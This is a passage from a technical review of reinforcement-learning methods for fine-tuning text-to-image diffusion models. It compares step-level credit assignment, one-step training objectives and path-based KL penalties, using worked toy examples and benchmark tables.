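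Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, tracked the predicted clean image x̂_0 across the denoising steps. In the early steps, the prediction's structure was chaotic and its CLIP score changed erratically. By the last steps, its reward had levelled off. They also prove that, for a perfectly trained model with a typical noise schedule, neighbouring latents become increasingly correlated as generation proceeds. They conclude that training on the earliest steps mostly adds variance, while training on the last ones encourages overfitting to the scorer. The theorem by itself supports neither claim, since it concerns how much a latent changes and not how much that change affects the score, so both claims rest on their training runs.

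### Learning the value of a latent

DPOK already included a remedy in 2023. Fan and colleagues trained a second network to predict the final score from a latent and its prompt, minimising the squared error ( r(x_0, c) − V̂(x_t, c) )². They weighted each step by r − V̂(x_t, c), the weight in the third row of the table above. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", the fine-tuned model reached an ImageReward score of 1.51 with this baseline and 0.86 without it. The aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.57 to 5.60. In training on the 183 Drawbench prompts together, the run with the value network reached a higher reward in less time.

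The dog-on-the-moon result comes from a single prompt, and a higher score at the end of a limited run could mean either faster learning or a higher maximum score. The Drawbench curves suggest that faster learning explains at least part of the difference. Neither result measures diversity.

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that estimates values for the policy. Several earlier critics for diffusion models decoded the predicted clean image into pixels and evaluated the result. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, argue that this is unsuitable because the early predictions are blurry and unlike the images that evaluators such as CLIP normally handle. Because a diffusion model has processed noisy latents throughout its pretraining, they instead copy the diffusion model itself, add a small output head that produces one number,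 and train the copy to predict the terminal reward from the noisy latent and the step number.

The new critic starts with badly scaled estimates, which can ruin the policy before the critic improves. Liang and colleagues therefore first train the critic for 15 iterations while the policy stays fixed. On GenEval, this raised the final score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.542 to 0.639. Warm-ups of 50 and 100 iterations helped less.

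The experiment compared the method with DDPO and GRPO over 300 iterations, using the same number of images per iteration for each. In the scores below for Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 is another model of human preferences.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| DDPO | 0.546 | 0.275 |
| GRPO | 0.589 | 0.378 |
| Critic on noisy latents | 0.639 | 0.391 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the margin over GRPO was smaller, 0.976 against 0.962 on GenEval, and DDPO diverged. (The base model scored only 0.201 there, far below the 63% in the Flow-GRPO experiments, probably because Liang and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance.)

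The gain is therefore a higher reward from the same number of images. The comparison does not hold compute equal, since the critic is a second large network that also needs training. The latent critic was faster than critics that work on decoded images, computing its values in 10 seconds compared with 28 to 35, and it scored higher on HPSv2.1, with 0.391 compared with 0.332 to 0.361.

The critic was also useful after training. Liang and colleagues used its gradient during sampling to move each latent towards a higher predicted score, without changing the model's weights. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one image guided this way scored higher on average than the best of several unguided images. On the larger model, it scored higher than a single unguided image but lower than the best of several. The critic had evidently learned something about which noisy latents lead to high scores.

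### Training on part of the chain

Training can skip the steps whose credit is least reliable instead of estimating each step's credit more accurately. AdaScope, a method by Yan and colleagues, chooses the range of steps to train on separately for each prompt. It starts at the step where changes in the CLIP score of the predicted image x̂_0 become steady, and stops at the step where the predicted image's reward levels off. On average, the range runs from about the 5th step after pure noise to the 32nd. AdaScope uses the predictions only to choose this range, and still uses the terminal reward as the training signal.

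Yan and colleagues added AdaScope to DDPO and measured how long Stable Diffusion 1.5 took to reach a PickScore of 22 on simple animal prompts. The time fell from 13.2 hours to 5.37. Much of the reduction came from faster batches, which took 2.65 minutes each instead of 4.55. Dividing the total time by the time per batch suggests that the number of batches also fell, from about 174 to 122, so the model learned more from each one. With DPOK, the total time fell from 14.0 hours to 6.76.

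They also compared diversity when the versions with and without AdaScope reached the target reward, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. Comparing at equal reward is sensible because images tend to become more alike as fine-tuning raises the reward. DDPO scored 0.624 without AdaScope and 0.679 with it. When the target was an aesthetic score of 7, it scored 0.581 without AdaScope and 0.672 with it. For DPOK at a PickScore of 22, the difference was small, 0.639 against 0.651. Training on a fixed range with the same average start and end gave lower rewards than choosing the range for each prompt.

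Methods differ in which steps they train on. According to *ReCAST* (2026), MixGRPO and TempFlow-GRPO concentrate the reward signal on the early, high-noise steps. B2-DiffuRL starts with the final, low-noise steps and works backwards. Both choices can be reasonable, because early steps have the most influence over what the image contains, but their credit also includes randomness from a larger number of later steps. Whether to train on early steps therefore depends on how accurately their credit can be estimated. The right steps may also depend on the reward. *ReCAST* gives each reward its own weighting over the steps, based on how well that reward distinguishes samples at each noise level.

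The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) covers PCPO, which gives each step credit in proportion to the size of its policy gradient. PCPO outperformed DanceGRPO, which credits all steps equally, and the gap was clearest on long chains. Chunk-GRPO instead gives neighbouring steps one shared advantage, because decisions at adjacent steps are highly correlated and estimating their advantages separately can add more noise than information.

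Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged by construction, but skipping or reweighting steps changes it. This would matter little if every step had its own weights. In the two-step chain, training only a while b stays at 0 still leads to the optimum, a = 2. But in a diffusion model one network performs all the steps. Suppose a single weight θ controls both shifts, with a = θ and b = −θ²/2. The best result is then at θ = 1, where a + b = 0.5. Training on the first step alone would keep increasing θ past 1, because it counts the benefit of a larger a but ignores the effect of θ on b, and the average reward would fall. This example is artificial, and the experiments with AdaScope show no such problem, but it does mean that a method that skips steps has to be justified by experiment.

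### Branching the chain

The value of a latent is the average score of the images it could become, so one can also estimate that value by finishing the latent several times. B2-DiffuRL runs the first part of the chain once, copies the latent, and completes it in three different ways. It keeps the best and worst of the three images as a pair. Both images share every step up to the branching point, so the difference between their scores must come from the steps after it.

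Training begins with the last 14 of the 20 steps and gradually extends to the whole chain. The reasoning is that once the later steps reliably produce well-aligned images, the final score depends more on the earlier steps, so it measures them better. The developers report that 50 epochs take about 36 hours, compared with 60 for DDPO, mostly because the method trains on fewer steps. Faster epochs alone do not show that the model reaches a given score sooner.

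The sample images suggest that B2-DiffuRL preserves more diversity than DDPO. After DDPO training, most images have a cartoon-like style, and almost all those for "a fox riding a bike" have a single-colour background. The B2-DiffuRL images mostly keep the base model's style. According to the developers, the two images in a pair usually share a style, so comparing them doesn't train the model to favour one style over another.

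*BranchGRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) branches the denoising chain repeatedly. All the images for a prompt start from the same noise. By default, the chain splits in two at steps 0, 3, 6 and 9 of 20, which gives 16 images, and the sampler computes each shared stretch only once. The siblings at a split get partly correlated noise, but each child on its own has the same distribution as an ordinary step. A step's credit depends on how the average score of all the images descended from the resulting latent compares with the averages for other latents at the same depth.

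Several methods were compared by fine-tuning FLUX.1 with HPSv2.1 under the same settings. "Steps trained" is the average number of network evaluations per image that contribute to the gradient.

| Method | Steps trained | Seconds per iteration | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 0.313 | 1.112 |
| DanceGRPO, all steps | 20 | 698 | 0.360 | 1.612 |
| DanceGRPO, 60% of steps | 12 | 469 | 0.353 | 1.517 |
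| MixGRPO | 5 | 289 | 0.359 | 1.594 |
| BranchGRPO | 13.7 | 493 | 0.363 | 1.603 |
| BranchGRPO, skipping some depths | 8.6 | 314 | 0.369 | 1.625 |
| BranchGRPO-Mix | 4.3 | 148 | 0.363 | 1.598 |

BranchGRPO's gain is mainly in speed. BranchGRPO-Mix takes about a fifth of DanceGRPO's time per iteration and gets nearly the same scores. According to the abstract, alignment scores improve by up to 16% over DanceGRPO, but in this table the best version is only 2.5% ahead on HPSv2.1. The table also compares different choices of which steps to train on. MixGRPO, which trains on 5 steps in a moving window, almost matches DanceGRPO trained on all 20. DanceGRPO trained on 12 steps does worse than either, and its training was unstable.

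Images that share a long stretch of the denoising chain might also turn out too similar. Li and colleagues compared 4,096 images from BranchGRPO with 4,096 from DanceGRPO and found that the two distributions were nearly identical, particularly in CLIP's embedding space, so branching appears to preserve diversity without increasing it.

Ding and Ye (2025), in *TreeGRPO*, use a similar tree but branch only inside a short window of consecutive steps, with deterministic sampling elsewhere. They pick the window at random for each epoch but favour early positions, arguing that fine-tuning mainly corrects the initial stages. They report that TreeGRPO trains 2.4 times faster than GRPO baselines and gets better scores for the same compute.

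Ding and Ye's averaging rule is questionable. They weight each branch by its probability under the sampler and argue that this reduces variance. But the sampler already produces likely branches more often, so weighting by probability counts that probability twice, and the plain average is the unbiased estimate. By their own formula, the variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when all the weights are equal. Averaging over branches reduces the variance, and the probability weights undo some of that reduction. Li and colleagues allow either kind of average and warn that probability weights can concentrate too much on a few likely images in a deep tree.

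Trees also improve the credit for early steps more than for late ones. In a very large tree for the two-step chain, starting from x_2 = 0, both tree methods would give the first step in the example a weight of 4 before any rescaling, which is its exact advantage. The second step would get −2.25 − (−6) = 3.75, although its true advantage is −0.25, because the methods compare its image with all the images in the tree instead of only those from the same x_1. B2-DiffuRL's pairs avoid this problem at the branching point, but all later steps still share one score.

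### The same optimum, reached sooner

All of these methods are designed to maximise the expected terminal reward. A baseline or an exact value function leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the best models are the same as under uniform credit. In the two-step chain, they are still all the models with a + b = 2. Skipped steps, probability weights and an inaccurate critic can change the path training takes, and in bad cases stop it before it reaches one of the best models, but they don't change the score of any image. A better estimator changes how quickly training approaches the highest-scoring images, which stay the same.

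Nobody trains to the optimum in practice, so the path training takes still affects the images users get. At a PickScore of 22, DDPO produces noticeably different sets of images with and without AdaScope. Many distributions of images have the same average score, and the estimator influences which of them a run passes through as its score rises.

Raising the reward faster helps only to the extent that the reward is a good one. When Liang and colleagues trained with GenEval as the only reward, their model drew the requested objects correctly but simplified the composition or left out the background, which GenEval does not check. A KL penalty slowed this, but runs with and without the penalty looked much the same at the same reward. Liang and colleagues observe that a stronger optimiser makes such flaws in the reward more visible, and recommend stopping training early.

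## Can the same reward be optimised without a multi-step process?

All the credit-assignment methods above keep DDPO's decision process and aim to improve training within it. Other methods optimise the same terminal reward without treating the denoising steps as actions. If they work as well as DDPO, the sequence of decisions comes from one way of estimating the gradient, and the task itself does not require it.

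### Reward-weighted regression

The simplest alternative reuses pretraining. It generates images from the current model, scores them, and trains on them with the ordinary denoising loss, as if they were a dataset. Each image gets a weight that grows with its score:

w(x_0, c) = exp( β · r(x_0, c) ) / Z

β controls how strongly the weighting favours high-scoring images, and Z normalises the weights. A cruder version keeps only the best-scoring tenth of the images. Both are forms of reward-weighted regression (RWR), which uses the one-step formulation and ignores the latents.

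The two-step chain can be optimised this way without using x_1. Its finished numbers follow N(a + b, 3). If a + b starts at 0 and β = 0.2, the weighted average of the numbers is 1.09, so fitting the model to the weighted numbers moves a + b to 1.09. The next two rounds move it to 1.59 and 1.81, approaching the optimum at 2.

It uses the exact density of x_0, whereas for real images RWR has to use the denoising loss, which gives only a bound on the log-likelihood. Black and colleagues therefore say that RWR has no proper theoretical justification for diffusion models and optimises the expected reward only "very approximately".

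*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* compares RWR with DDPO on the two file-size tasks and the aesthetic task. DDPO reached a higher reward on all three for the same number of scored images. The paper attributes this to the multi-step formulation, but the two methods also collected data differently. RWR generated 10,000 images per round and made 400 updates on them, while DDPO generated 256 and made 4 updates. Over 50,000 images, RWR would collect new data 5 times and DDPO about 195 times, so DDPO trained on images from a much more recent version of the model.

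To isolate the effect of stale data, Black and colleagues divided RWR's images into smaller, more frequent rounds. This helped up to a point and then made results worse, and no setting matched DDPO's final reward. Stale data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, the number of updates per round stayed the same, so overfitting to small rounds may have held RWR back. With batches of 128, RWR used each image about 5 times in a round of 10,000, and would use it about 50 times in a round of 1,000.

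RWR and DDPO also differ in how they use bad images. RWR's weights are never negative, so a bad image has little influence on training, whereas DDPO makes the steps that produced it less likely. We therefore can't tell from the 2023 comparison whether RWR did worse because it ignored the sequence or because it made so little use of bad images.

### Differentiating through the sampler

A second group of methods treats the whole chain as one long computation, much like the layers of a deep network. Once the random draws are fixed, the finished image is a differentiable function of the weights. If the scorer is differentiable too, the chain rule gives

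∇_θ r(x_0, c) = Σ_t ( ∂r / ∂x_(t-1) ) · ( ∂μ_θ(x_t, c, t) / ∂θ )

The first factor measures how sensitive the score is to the latent x_(t-1), including that latent's effect through the later steps. The second measures how the weights affect the step that produced that latent. Differentiation gives each step's contribution directly, without a value function or trying different actions.

The earlier episode in the two-step chain ended at x_0 = 1.6, where the slope of the reward is −2(1.6 − 2) = 0.8, so the update is +0.8 for both a and b. Across episodes at a = b = 0, these updates average 4, which is the true gradient, and have a variance of 12. The variance was 106 for uniform credit with a simple baseline, and 54 and 66 with an exact value function.

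DRaFT and AlignProp both work this way. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes this family of methods. ReFL, an early member, scores an approximate, one-step prediction of the finished image. DRaFT scores the image that the full sampler produces. To save memory, it backpropagates through only part of the chain and recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. Adjoint matching is a more memory-efficient way to compute such gradients.

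In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) call reward backpropagation highly effective but say that memory use and exploding gradients limit it to the low-noise steps. If so, training changes the early steps, which settle the layout, only because they share weights with the later ones. Reward backpropagation also needs a differentiable scorer, so it cannot use GenEval's object checks or a test of whether the model spelled a sign correctly. In a review of earlier work, Xue and colleagues say that it carries a higher risk of reward exploitation, but they do not test this there.

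### Training on finished images, good and bad

DiffusionNFT returns to finished images but also learns from the bad ones. For each prompt, the current model generates a group of images, and the algorithm converts their scores to a goodness g between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a score equal to the group's average. It then throws the latents away. As in pretraining, it mixes each finished image with fresh noise ε at a random noise level, and the network predicts the velocity v = ε − x_0 from the mixture. The loss is

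g · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − g) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

v⁺ = v_old + β(v_θ − v_old)

v⁻ = v_old − β(v_θ − v_old)

where v_old is the prediction of the model that generated the images and β is now a setting for the size of the change. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, show that this amounts to ordinary regression towards the target

v_old + ( (2g − 1) / β ) · ( v − v_old )

Suppose β = 1, the old model predicts 3 for one coordinate of the velocity, and the finished image implies 5. The target is then 5 if the image was excellent (g = 1), 3 if it was average, and 1 if it was terrible (g = 0). Training therefore moves the prediction toward the velocity implied by a good image and away from the velocity implied by a bad one. The loss doesn't use the probability of a denoising step, so any sampler can generate the images, including a deterministic one.

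Zheng and colleagues compared DiffusionNFT with Flow-GRPO on four rewards, training on one reward at a time, and report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster in wall-clock time. The often-quoted figure of 25 is the best of the four results. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the base model and trained at 512 by 512 pixels, with 24 images per prompt and 10 sampling steps. On GenEval, DiffusionNFT reached a score of 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95.

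The two methods differ in more than their formulation. DiffusionNFT didn't use classifier-free guidance, which is why its base model started at only 0.24 on GenEval. Flow-GRPO trained with guidance, which requires a second prediction from the network at every step. DiffusionNFT can also collect its images with deterministic samplers, which gave better results than stochastic ones in the paper's own tests, especially on PickScore.

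DiffusionNFT ignores the sequence of latents, as RWR does, yet it outpaces a method built on DDPO's decision process. In an ablation that removed the negative half of its loss, its reward collapsed almost immediately. RWR's poor results in 2023 are therefore weak evidence that reward fine-tuning needs a sequence of decisions.

### What the latents add to the gradient

Xue and colleagues explain mathematically why leaving out the latents might help. Pretraining is a form of denoising score matching. The score is the gradient of the log density, which points from a noisy latent towards more probable ones, and is unrelated to the reward. The network can learn it from pairs of noisy and clean images, where the target for each pair is the direction from x_t back to the clean image x_0.

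They prove that DDPO's log-likelihood for a single step amounts to the same kind of loss with a different target. The target now comes from the next latent, x_(t-1), which is itself still noisy. Averaged over many chains, the two targets agree, so the same network minimises both losses. With the reward included, the result for one step of DDPO is

DDPO gradient = −α_t · ∇_θ E[ A(x_0, c) · ‖ s_θ(x_t, t, c) − ∇ log p(x_t | x_0) ‖² ]

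Here A is the score minus a baseline, s_θ is the network's estimate of the score-matching direction, and α_t is a positive number that depends only on the timestep. The right-hand side no longer contains x_(t-1). DDPO's update is, on average, a reweighted version of the pretraining update on finished images.

The reason is that the reward depends only on x_0. Once we know x_t and x_0, the exact place where x_(t-1) fell between them is pure chance and has no bearing on the score. DDPO's target includes that chance, and the clean target averages it out. Xue and colleagues calculate the extra variance. For a flow-matching model with the current latent at noise level s and the next at s′, it is

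κ = (1 − s)² s′² / ( s² · ( s²(1 − s′)² − s′²(1 − s)² ) )

for each coordinate. To get a sense of the size, suppose the "images" are single numbers from N(0, 1) and s = 0.5. The clean target has a variance of 2. Using a next latent at level 0.4 adds 3.2, and using one at 0.475 adds 18. Smaller steps thus make each target noisier, although a longer chain also has more steps to average over.

The effect is visible in the two-step chain as well. DDPO multiplies r + 7 by e_1 to update a, and by e_0 to update b. The one-step formulation multiplies it by x_0/3 for both, which is the average value of either noise term among chains that end at x_0. Both methods average the true gradient of 4 at a = b = 0, but the variance drops from 106 to 62. That is about as good as an exact value function, and it comes from discarding information about the path. (Like the RWR example, this calculation needs the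 exact density of x_0.)

The theorem describes an idealised case, with averages taken over unlimited data and no error from finite step sizes. It holds only while the model being trained is still the model that generated the images, so it does not cover later updates on the same batch or the effect of clipping. It also requires the sampler's latents to have exactly the same distribution as latents made by adding noise to the finished images. Haussmann and Pardoux proved in 1986 that a perfect reversal of a noising process has this property, but Sheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning can break it.

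Experiments support the claim about variance, at least in pretraining. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, two small-image datasets, models trained on noisy targets learned but took considerably longer to reach a given quality.

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) applies the theory. Like RWR, it uses the one-step formulation, but it weights the pretraining loss by an advantage that can be negative. The loss is used in place of the image's log-likelihood, which is unknown. In the experiments, AWM trained on each finished image at six noise levels. Its GPU hours compare with Flow-GRPO's as follows:

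| Base model and reward | Flow-GRPO | AWM | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text accuracy | 0.89 in 416 hours | 0.92 in 22 hours | 19.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.01 in 956 hours | 23.11 in 28 hours | 34.7 |
| FLUX, text accuracy | 0.95 in 344 hours | 0.95 in 40 hours | 8.5 |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08 in 339 hours | 23.08 in 50 hours | 6.8 |

On GenEval, AWM matched Flow-GRPO's score of 0.95 in about a sixteenth of the time and later reached 0.985. An earlier configuration of AWM was only 8 times faster on the same test, so better settings account for about a factor of two in the speed-up. AWM also trains without guidance and uses a more advanced sampler. The variance theorem probably explains some of the speed-up, but these results don't show how much.

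### When the latents no longer match the images

The mismatch between latents and finished images also matters in practice. Wan and colleagues use it to explain why DiffusionNFT is prone to collapse. At any latent, they compare two velocities: the one that the sampler actually uses, and the one that a perfectly trained network would predict after seeing the model's own images with noise added. Call the difference the gap. With β = 1, the training pressure on the prediction at that latent is proportional to

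2 · (direction that improves the reward) + (2q − 1) · gap

where q is the average goodness of the images that the latent could have come from. Good images pull the prediction across the gap and bad ones push it away. The two cancel only when q is exactly 0.5. A latent of pure noise contains no information about the image, so there q is 0.5. Later latents increasingly reveal how good the image will be, q moves away from 0.5, and an unwanted push remains.

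In effect, q is a value function on the goodness scale, estimated backwards from finished images. DiffusionNFT has no states or actions, but its latents still differ in how good an image they are likely to produce, so this difference does not come from treating the steps as decisions.

Wan and colleagues found that training on only the good half or only the bad half of the loss led to collapse, as did training on both halves when the newest model generated every batch. DiffusionNFT avoids this by generating images with a slowly updated average of recent models and keeping predictions close to it, but the speed of that average needs tuning for each task. Making two updates per batch also prevented collapse, but training was 15 times slower. These experiments complicate the interpretation of DiffusionNFT's ablation, since bad images may matter partly because they cancel an error that the good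 ones introduce.

DiffusionART, their own method, uses the latents again. For each prompt, it computes the covariance between the finished images and their rewards, which gives a single direction from worse images to better ones. It then trains the network to shift its velocity in that direction at the latents the sampler visited. A second update pulls back predictions that have drifted too far. The method needs no step likelihoods, and it uses the same direction at every step for a given prompt, so it doesn't estimate how much each step contributed to the reward.

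On HunyuanVideo, a 13-billion-parameter video model, DiffusionART reached the reward levels of DiffusionNFT and a fast version of Flow-GRPO in about a twelfth of the GPU hours. The reward combined visual and motion quality. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionART only matched the most efficient competitor, though without the tuning.

*Neighbor GRPO* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2025) keeps GRPO's step-by-step objective but uses a deterministic sampler, whose steps have no probabilities. It generates a group of images from slightly different versions of the same noise. At each step, it defines an imaginary policy that jumps from one denoising chain to another and is most likely to choose chains with nearby latents. Training makes jumps towards high-scoring chains more probable, which in practice moves the latent closer to the latents in those chains. The policy is used only in training and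 no jump ever takes place, so the method uses the mathematics of a decision process to model decisions that the generator never makes.

### The same objective, but not necessarily the same model

AWM and DiffusionNFT can raise the expected terminal reward using finished images alone, and the backpropagation methods can do so without any policy. The objective therefore doesn't require a multi-step decision process. The sampler still takes many steps to make an image, but treating them as actions is only one way to compute the gradient.

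These methods optimise different approximations of the same quantity, so they are not necessarily interchangeable. In theory, each noise level should have a certain weight in AWM's substitute for the log-likelihood, but Xue and colleagues got better results with simpler weights. Backpropagating through only the last steps gives a gradient that leaves out part of the chain.

The training procedure can also favour some solutions over others with equal reward, an effect known as implicit regularisation. In the two-step chain, for example, plain gradient ascent split the shift evenly between a and b. Methods that add noise to finished images favour different solutions from DDPO, because they train the network on those noised images, while DDPO trains it on the latents produced during sampling. Two methods can therefore reach the same score through different denoising paths. Because training stops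 before the optimum, they may also produce different images.

A fair comparison needs models with the same reward. In the FLUX rows of the table, AWM and Flow-GRPO have equal scores, but the table compares the hours they took, not their images. Zheng and colleagues report nearly equal GenEval scores for a DiffusionNFT model (0.94) and a Flow-GRPO model (0.95). The DiffusionNFT model had a much higher aesthetic score, 6.01 against 5.32, but it had also trained on PickScore, HPSv2.1 and other rewards, while the Flow-GRPO model had trained only on GenEval, so the difference may have nothing to do with the algorithms. A better test would train a model with each algorithm on the same reward, stop at the same score, and compare the diversity of their images, as Yan and colleagues did for DDPO with and without AdaScope.

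## What in the training objective depends on the path to the image?

The terminal reward depends only on the finished image, so a method can raise it without reference to the latents. Many practical objectives add other terms. DPOK and Flow-GRPO subtract a penalty that accumulates over the denoising steps, and several newer methods reward individual steps. With such terms, two chains that end in the same image can receive different totals.

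### The path penalty

Fan and colleagues wanted to penalise the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models' finished images, but could not compute it without the density of x_0. Their Lemma 4.2 gives an upper bound that is easy to compute:

KL( p_θ(x_0 | c) ‖ p_base(x_0 | c) ) ≤ Σ_t E[ KL( p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) ‖ p_base(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) ) ]

The right-hand side is the path penalty, with the expectation taken over the latents that the fine-tuned model produces. When the fine-tuned and base models have the same variance σ_t² at each step, each term is ‖μ_θ − μ_base‖² / (2σ_t²).

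The proof has two parts. First, the divergence between whole chains is at least as large as the divergence between finished images, because discarding the latents cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Second, the divergence between chains splits into one term per step, because the log probability of a chain is a sum over its steps and the initial noise has the same distribution in both models.

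By the chain rule for KL divergence (a step not in the DPOK paper), the right-hand side is larger by the average divergence between the two models' distributions over paths to the same image. The path penalty therefore penalizes the model both for making different images and for reaching the same image by a different path.

In the two-step chain, where training can add a constant shift a in the first step and b in the second, the path penalty is a²/2 + b²/2. A penalty on the final number alone would be (a + b)²/6. All splits with a + b = 2 give the same average reward, but the path penalty is 1 when a = b = 1, 2 when a = 2 and b = 0, and 17 for the detour a = 5 and b = −3.

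Let β now stand for the weight on the penalty, and set β = 4. With the path penalty, training maximises

−( (a + b − 2)² + 3 ) − 4 · ( a² + b² ) / 2

With the path penalty, the maximum is at a = b = 0.5, so the average result is 1.0. With the penalty on the final number, the maximum is at a + b = 1.2, however that sum is split between a and b. The path penalty therefore determines the split and also lowers the average result. It is stricter because training cannot shift the initial noise x_2. If training could shift x_2, the two penalties would be equal when the shift was divided equally among all three sources of noise.

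DPOK's penalty has a small weight. In the single-prompt experiments, Fan and colleagues multiplied the reward by 10 and the penalty by 0.01, so β was 0.001 in the notation used here, and in the multi-prompt runs it was a tenth of that. A small β can still matter, because the penalty sums differences over thousands of coordinates at every step. On the prompt "A green colored rabbit", training without the penalty sometimes gave over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, while training with it reached high scores for both ImageReward and aesthetics.

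### The gradient term that DPOK drops

The fine-tuned model affects the path penalty in two ways: by what it does at each latent, and by which latents it reaches. Write KL_t(x_t) for the divergence of the step taken from x_t. The exact gradient of the penalty is then

Σ_t E[ ∇_θ KL_t(x_t) ] + Σ_t E[ KL_t(x_t) · Σ_(s>t) ∇_θ log p_θ(x_(s-1) | x_s, c) ]

Steps with s > t are closer to pure noise, so the sampler takes them earlier. The second sum assigns later penalties to these earlier steps. If a step tends to lead to latents where the model departs strongly from the base model, this term makes the step less likely. Fan and colleagues leave out the second sum to save computation, and report that the first sum alone works well.

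With constant shifts, the omission makes no difference, because the second step's penalty is b²/2 wherever the first step ends up. It matters when the later penalty depends on the latent. Suppose the second step always covers half the remaining distance to 2, so its shift is (2 − x_1)/2 and its penalty is (2 − x_1)²/8. A first step that lands near 2 now removes most of the second step's penalty. With β = 4, the exact gradient leads to a = 0.55, and DPOK's shortened gradient to a = 0.22.

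The exact objective thus rewards the first step for producing a latent at which the second step's penalty is small, apart from any effect on the final score. DPOK's update does not include this incentive, and neither does Flow-GRPO's, judging by the objective given in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*. That objective evaluates the penalty at latents that an earlier version of the model has already sampled, so differentiating the penalty cannot change which latents the model visits.

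### Why the initial noise biases the result

If the KL penalty applies to finished images, the optimum is the tilted distribution, which is the base distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) showed that a KL penalty on the denoising path generally leads to a different distribution of finished images.

Take one particular draw of initial noise x_T, and let q be any distribution over the rest of the chain. The objective for this x_T is E_q[ r(x_0) ] − β · KL( q ‖ p_base( · | x_T ) ). One can rewrite it as

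β · log Z(x_T) − β · KL( q ‖ q* )

where

q*(x_0, ..., x_(T-1) | x_T) = p_base(x_0, ..., x_(T-1) | x_T) · exp( r(x_0)/β ) / Z(x_T)

Z(x_T) = E_base[ exp( r(x_0)/β ) | x_T ]

A KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is q = q*. This is the base chain multiplied by exp(r/β), as intended, but with a separate normalising constant for each x_T.

Some draws of the noise x_T lead to high-scoring images more often than others, and Z(x_T) is larger for these draws. The tilted distribution would take more of its images from them. However, the sampler always draws x_T from the same Gaussian, and dividing by Z(x_T) removes the extra weight that the better draws would have had. Training can therefore improve the images that come from each draw, but it cannot make the better draws more frequent.

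The two-step chain shows the size of the effect when training can give each step any distribution, rather than only shift it by a constant. With β still at 4, the tilted distribution is N(1.2, 1.2), whereas the path penalty produces N(1.0, 1.25). Z is 0.71 for an initial draw of 2 and 0.23 for a draw of −1. To reach the tilted distribution, the sampler would have to draw x_2 from N(0.4, 0.8) instead of N(0, 1).

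The bias is worst with a deterministic sampler, where the initial noise x_T determines the image. Dividing by Z(x_T) then cancels the effect of the reward, so fine-tuning with this objective changes nothing. Some researchers have dealt with the bias by learning a new distribution for the initial noise, which requires an additional model.

### The memoryless noise schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead change how much noise the sampler adds during training. If the base model's finished image is statistically independent of x_T, then Z(x_T) is the same number for every draw, and the optimum is the tilted distribution after all. They call such a sampler memoryless. For a flow-matching model at noise level s, their schedule is

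σ_s² = 2s / (1 − s)

Under the memoryless schedule, the noise is unbounded at the start of the chain and falls to zero at the end. The heavy early noise removes all trace of the initial draw, and the later steps can still produce a clean image. For ordinary diffusion models, this schedule is the original sampler of Ho and colleagues in the limit of many small steps. The bias is therefore mainly a problem for samplers that use less noise than this schedule.

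A memoryless chain still has a path penalty, but the penalty no longer steers the model away from the intended images. At the optimum, the fine-tuned model reaches each image by the same paths as the base model and differs only in how often it produces each image. The additional penalty for taking different paths is therefore zero.

Sheng and colleagues found that switching to a deterministic sampler after training can change the average reward. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that σ_s² = 2s/(1 − s) is the only schedule in their family that guarantees the tilted distribution whichever sampler is used after training. Flow-GRPO's schedule has the same shape, but at its usual setting its variance is 0.49 · s/(1 − s), about a quarter as large, so the guarantee does not cover it.

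The training algorithm, adjoint matching, rests on a formula for the best change at each latent. In the limit of small steps, the ideal shift in a step's mean is

σ_t² · ∇ log Z(x_t), with Z(x_t) = E_base[ exp( r(x_0)/β ) | x_t ]

The shift points towards latents from which the base model would more often reach a high-scoring image. The algorithm estimates this shift by running a full chain, taking the gradient of the reward at the finished image, and carrying that gradient backwards through the base model's steps. It then trains the network to differ from the base model by the estimated shift.

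This calculation also omits terms that an exact derivative would include, which describe how a change in one latent alters the later penalties and the later changes that fine-tuning makes. These two effects cancel on average at the optimum, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that omitting them does not change the optimum. DPOK has no such cancellation, so the two answers in the modified two-step example differ even after training has converged.

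The direct evidence for the bias is a small experiment with a one-dimensional flow model, where fine-tuning with constant noise gave the wrong distribution and fine-tuning with memoryless noise gave the intended tilted distribution. The team then fine-tuned its own text-to-image model on ImageReward with 40,000 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The table gives scores for noise-free sampling. Diversity is the average difference between images made for the same prompt, measured with the DreamSim network.

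| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 19.07 | 23.06 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT, last step only | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.4 |
| Adjoint matching, lower reward weight | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint matching, higher reward weight | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.2 |

DRaFT and the higher-weight version of adjoint matching have almost the same HPSv2 score, so comparing them is reasonably fair. Adjoint matching kept much more of the base model's diversity. However, DRaFT and ReFL have no explicit KL penalty and rely on early stopping and similar measures to stay near the base model. So the comparison supports adjoint matching as a whole, and the one-dimensional experiment is better evidence for the noise schedule.

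### Refinements in 2026

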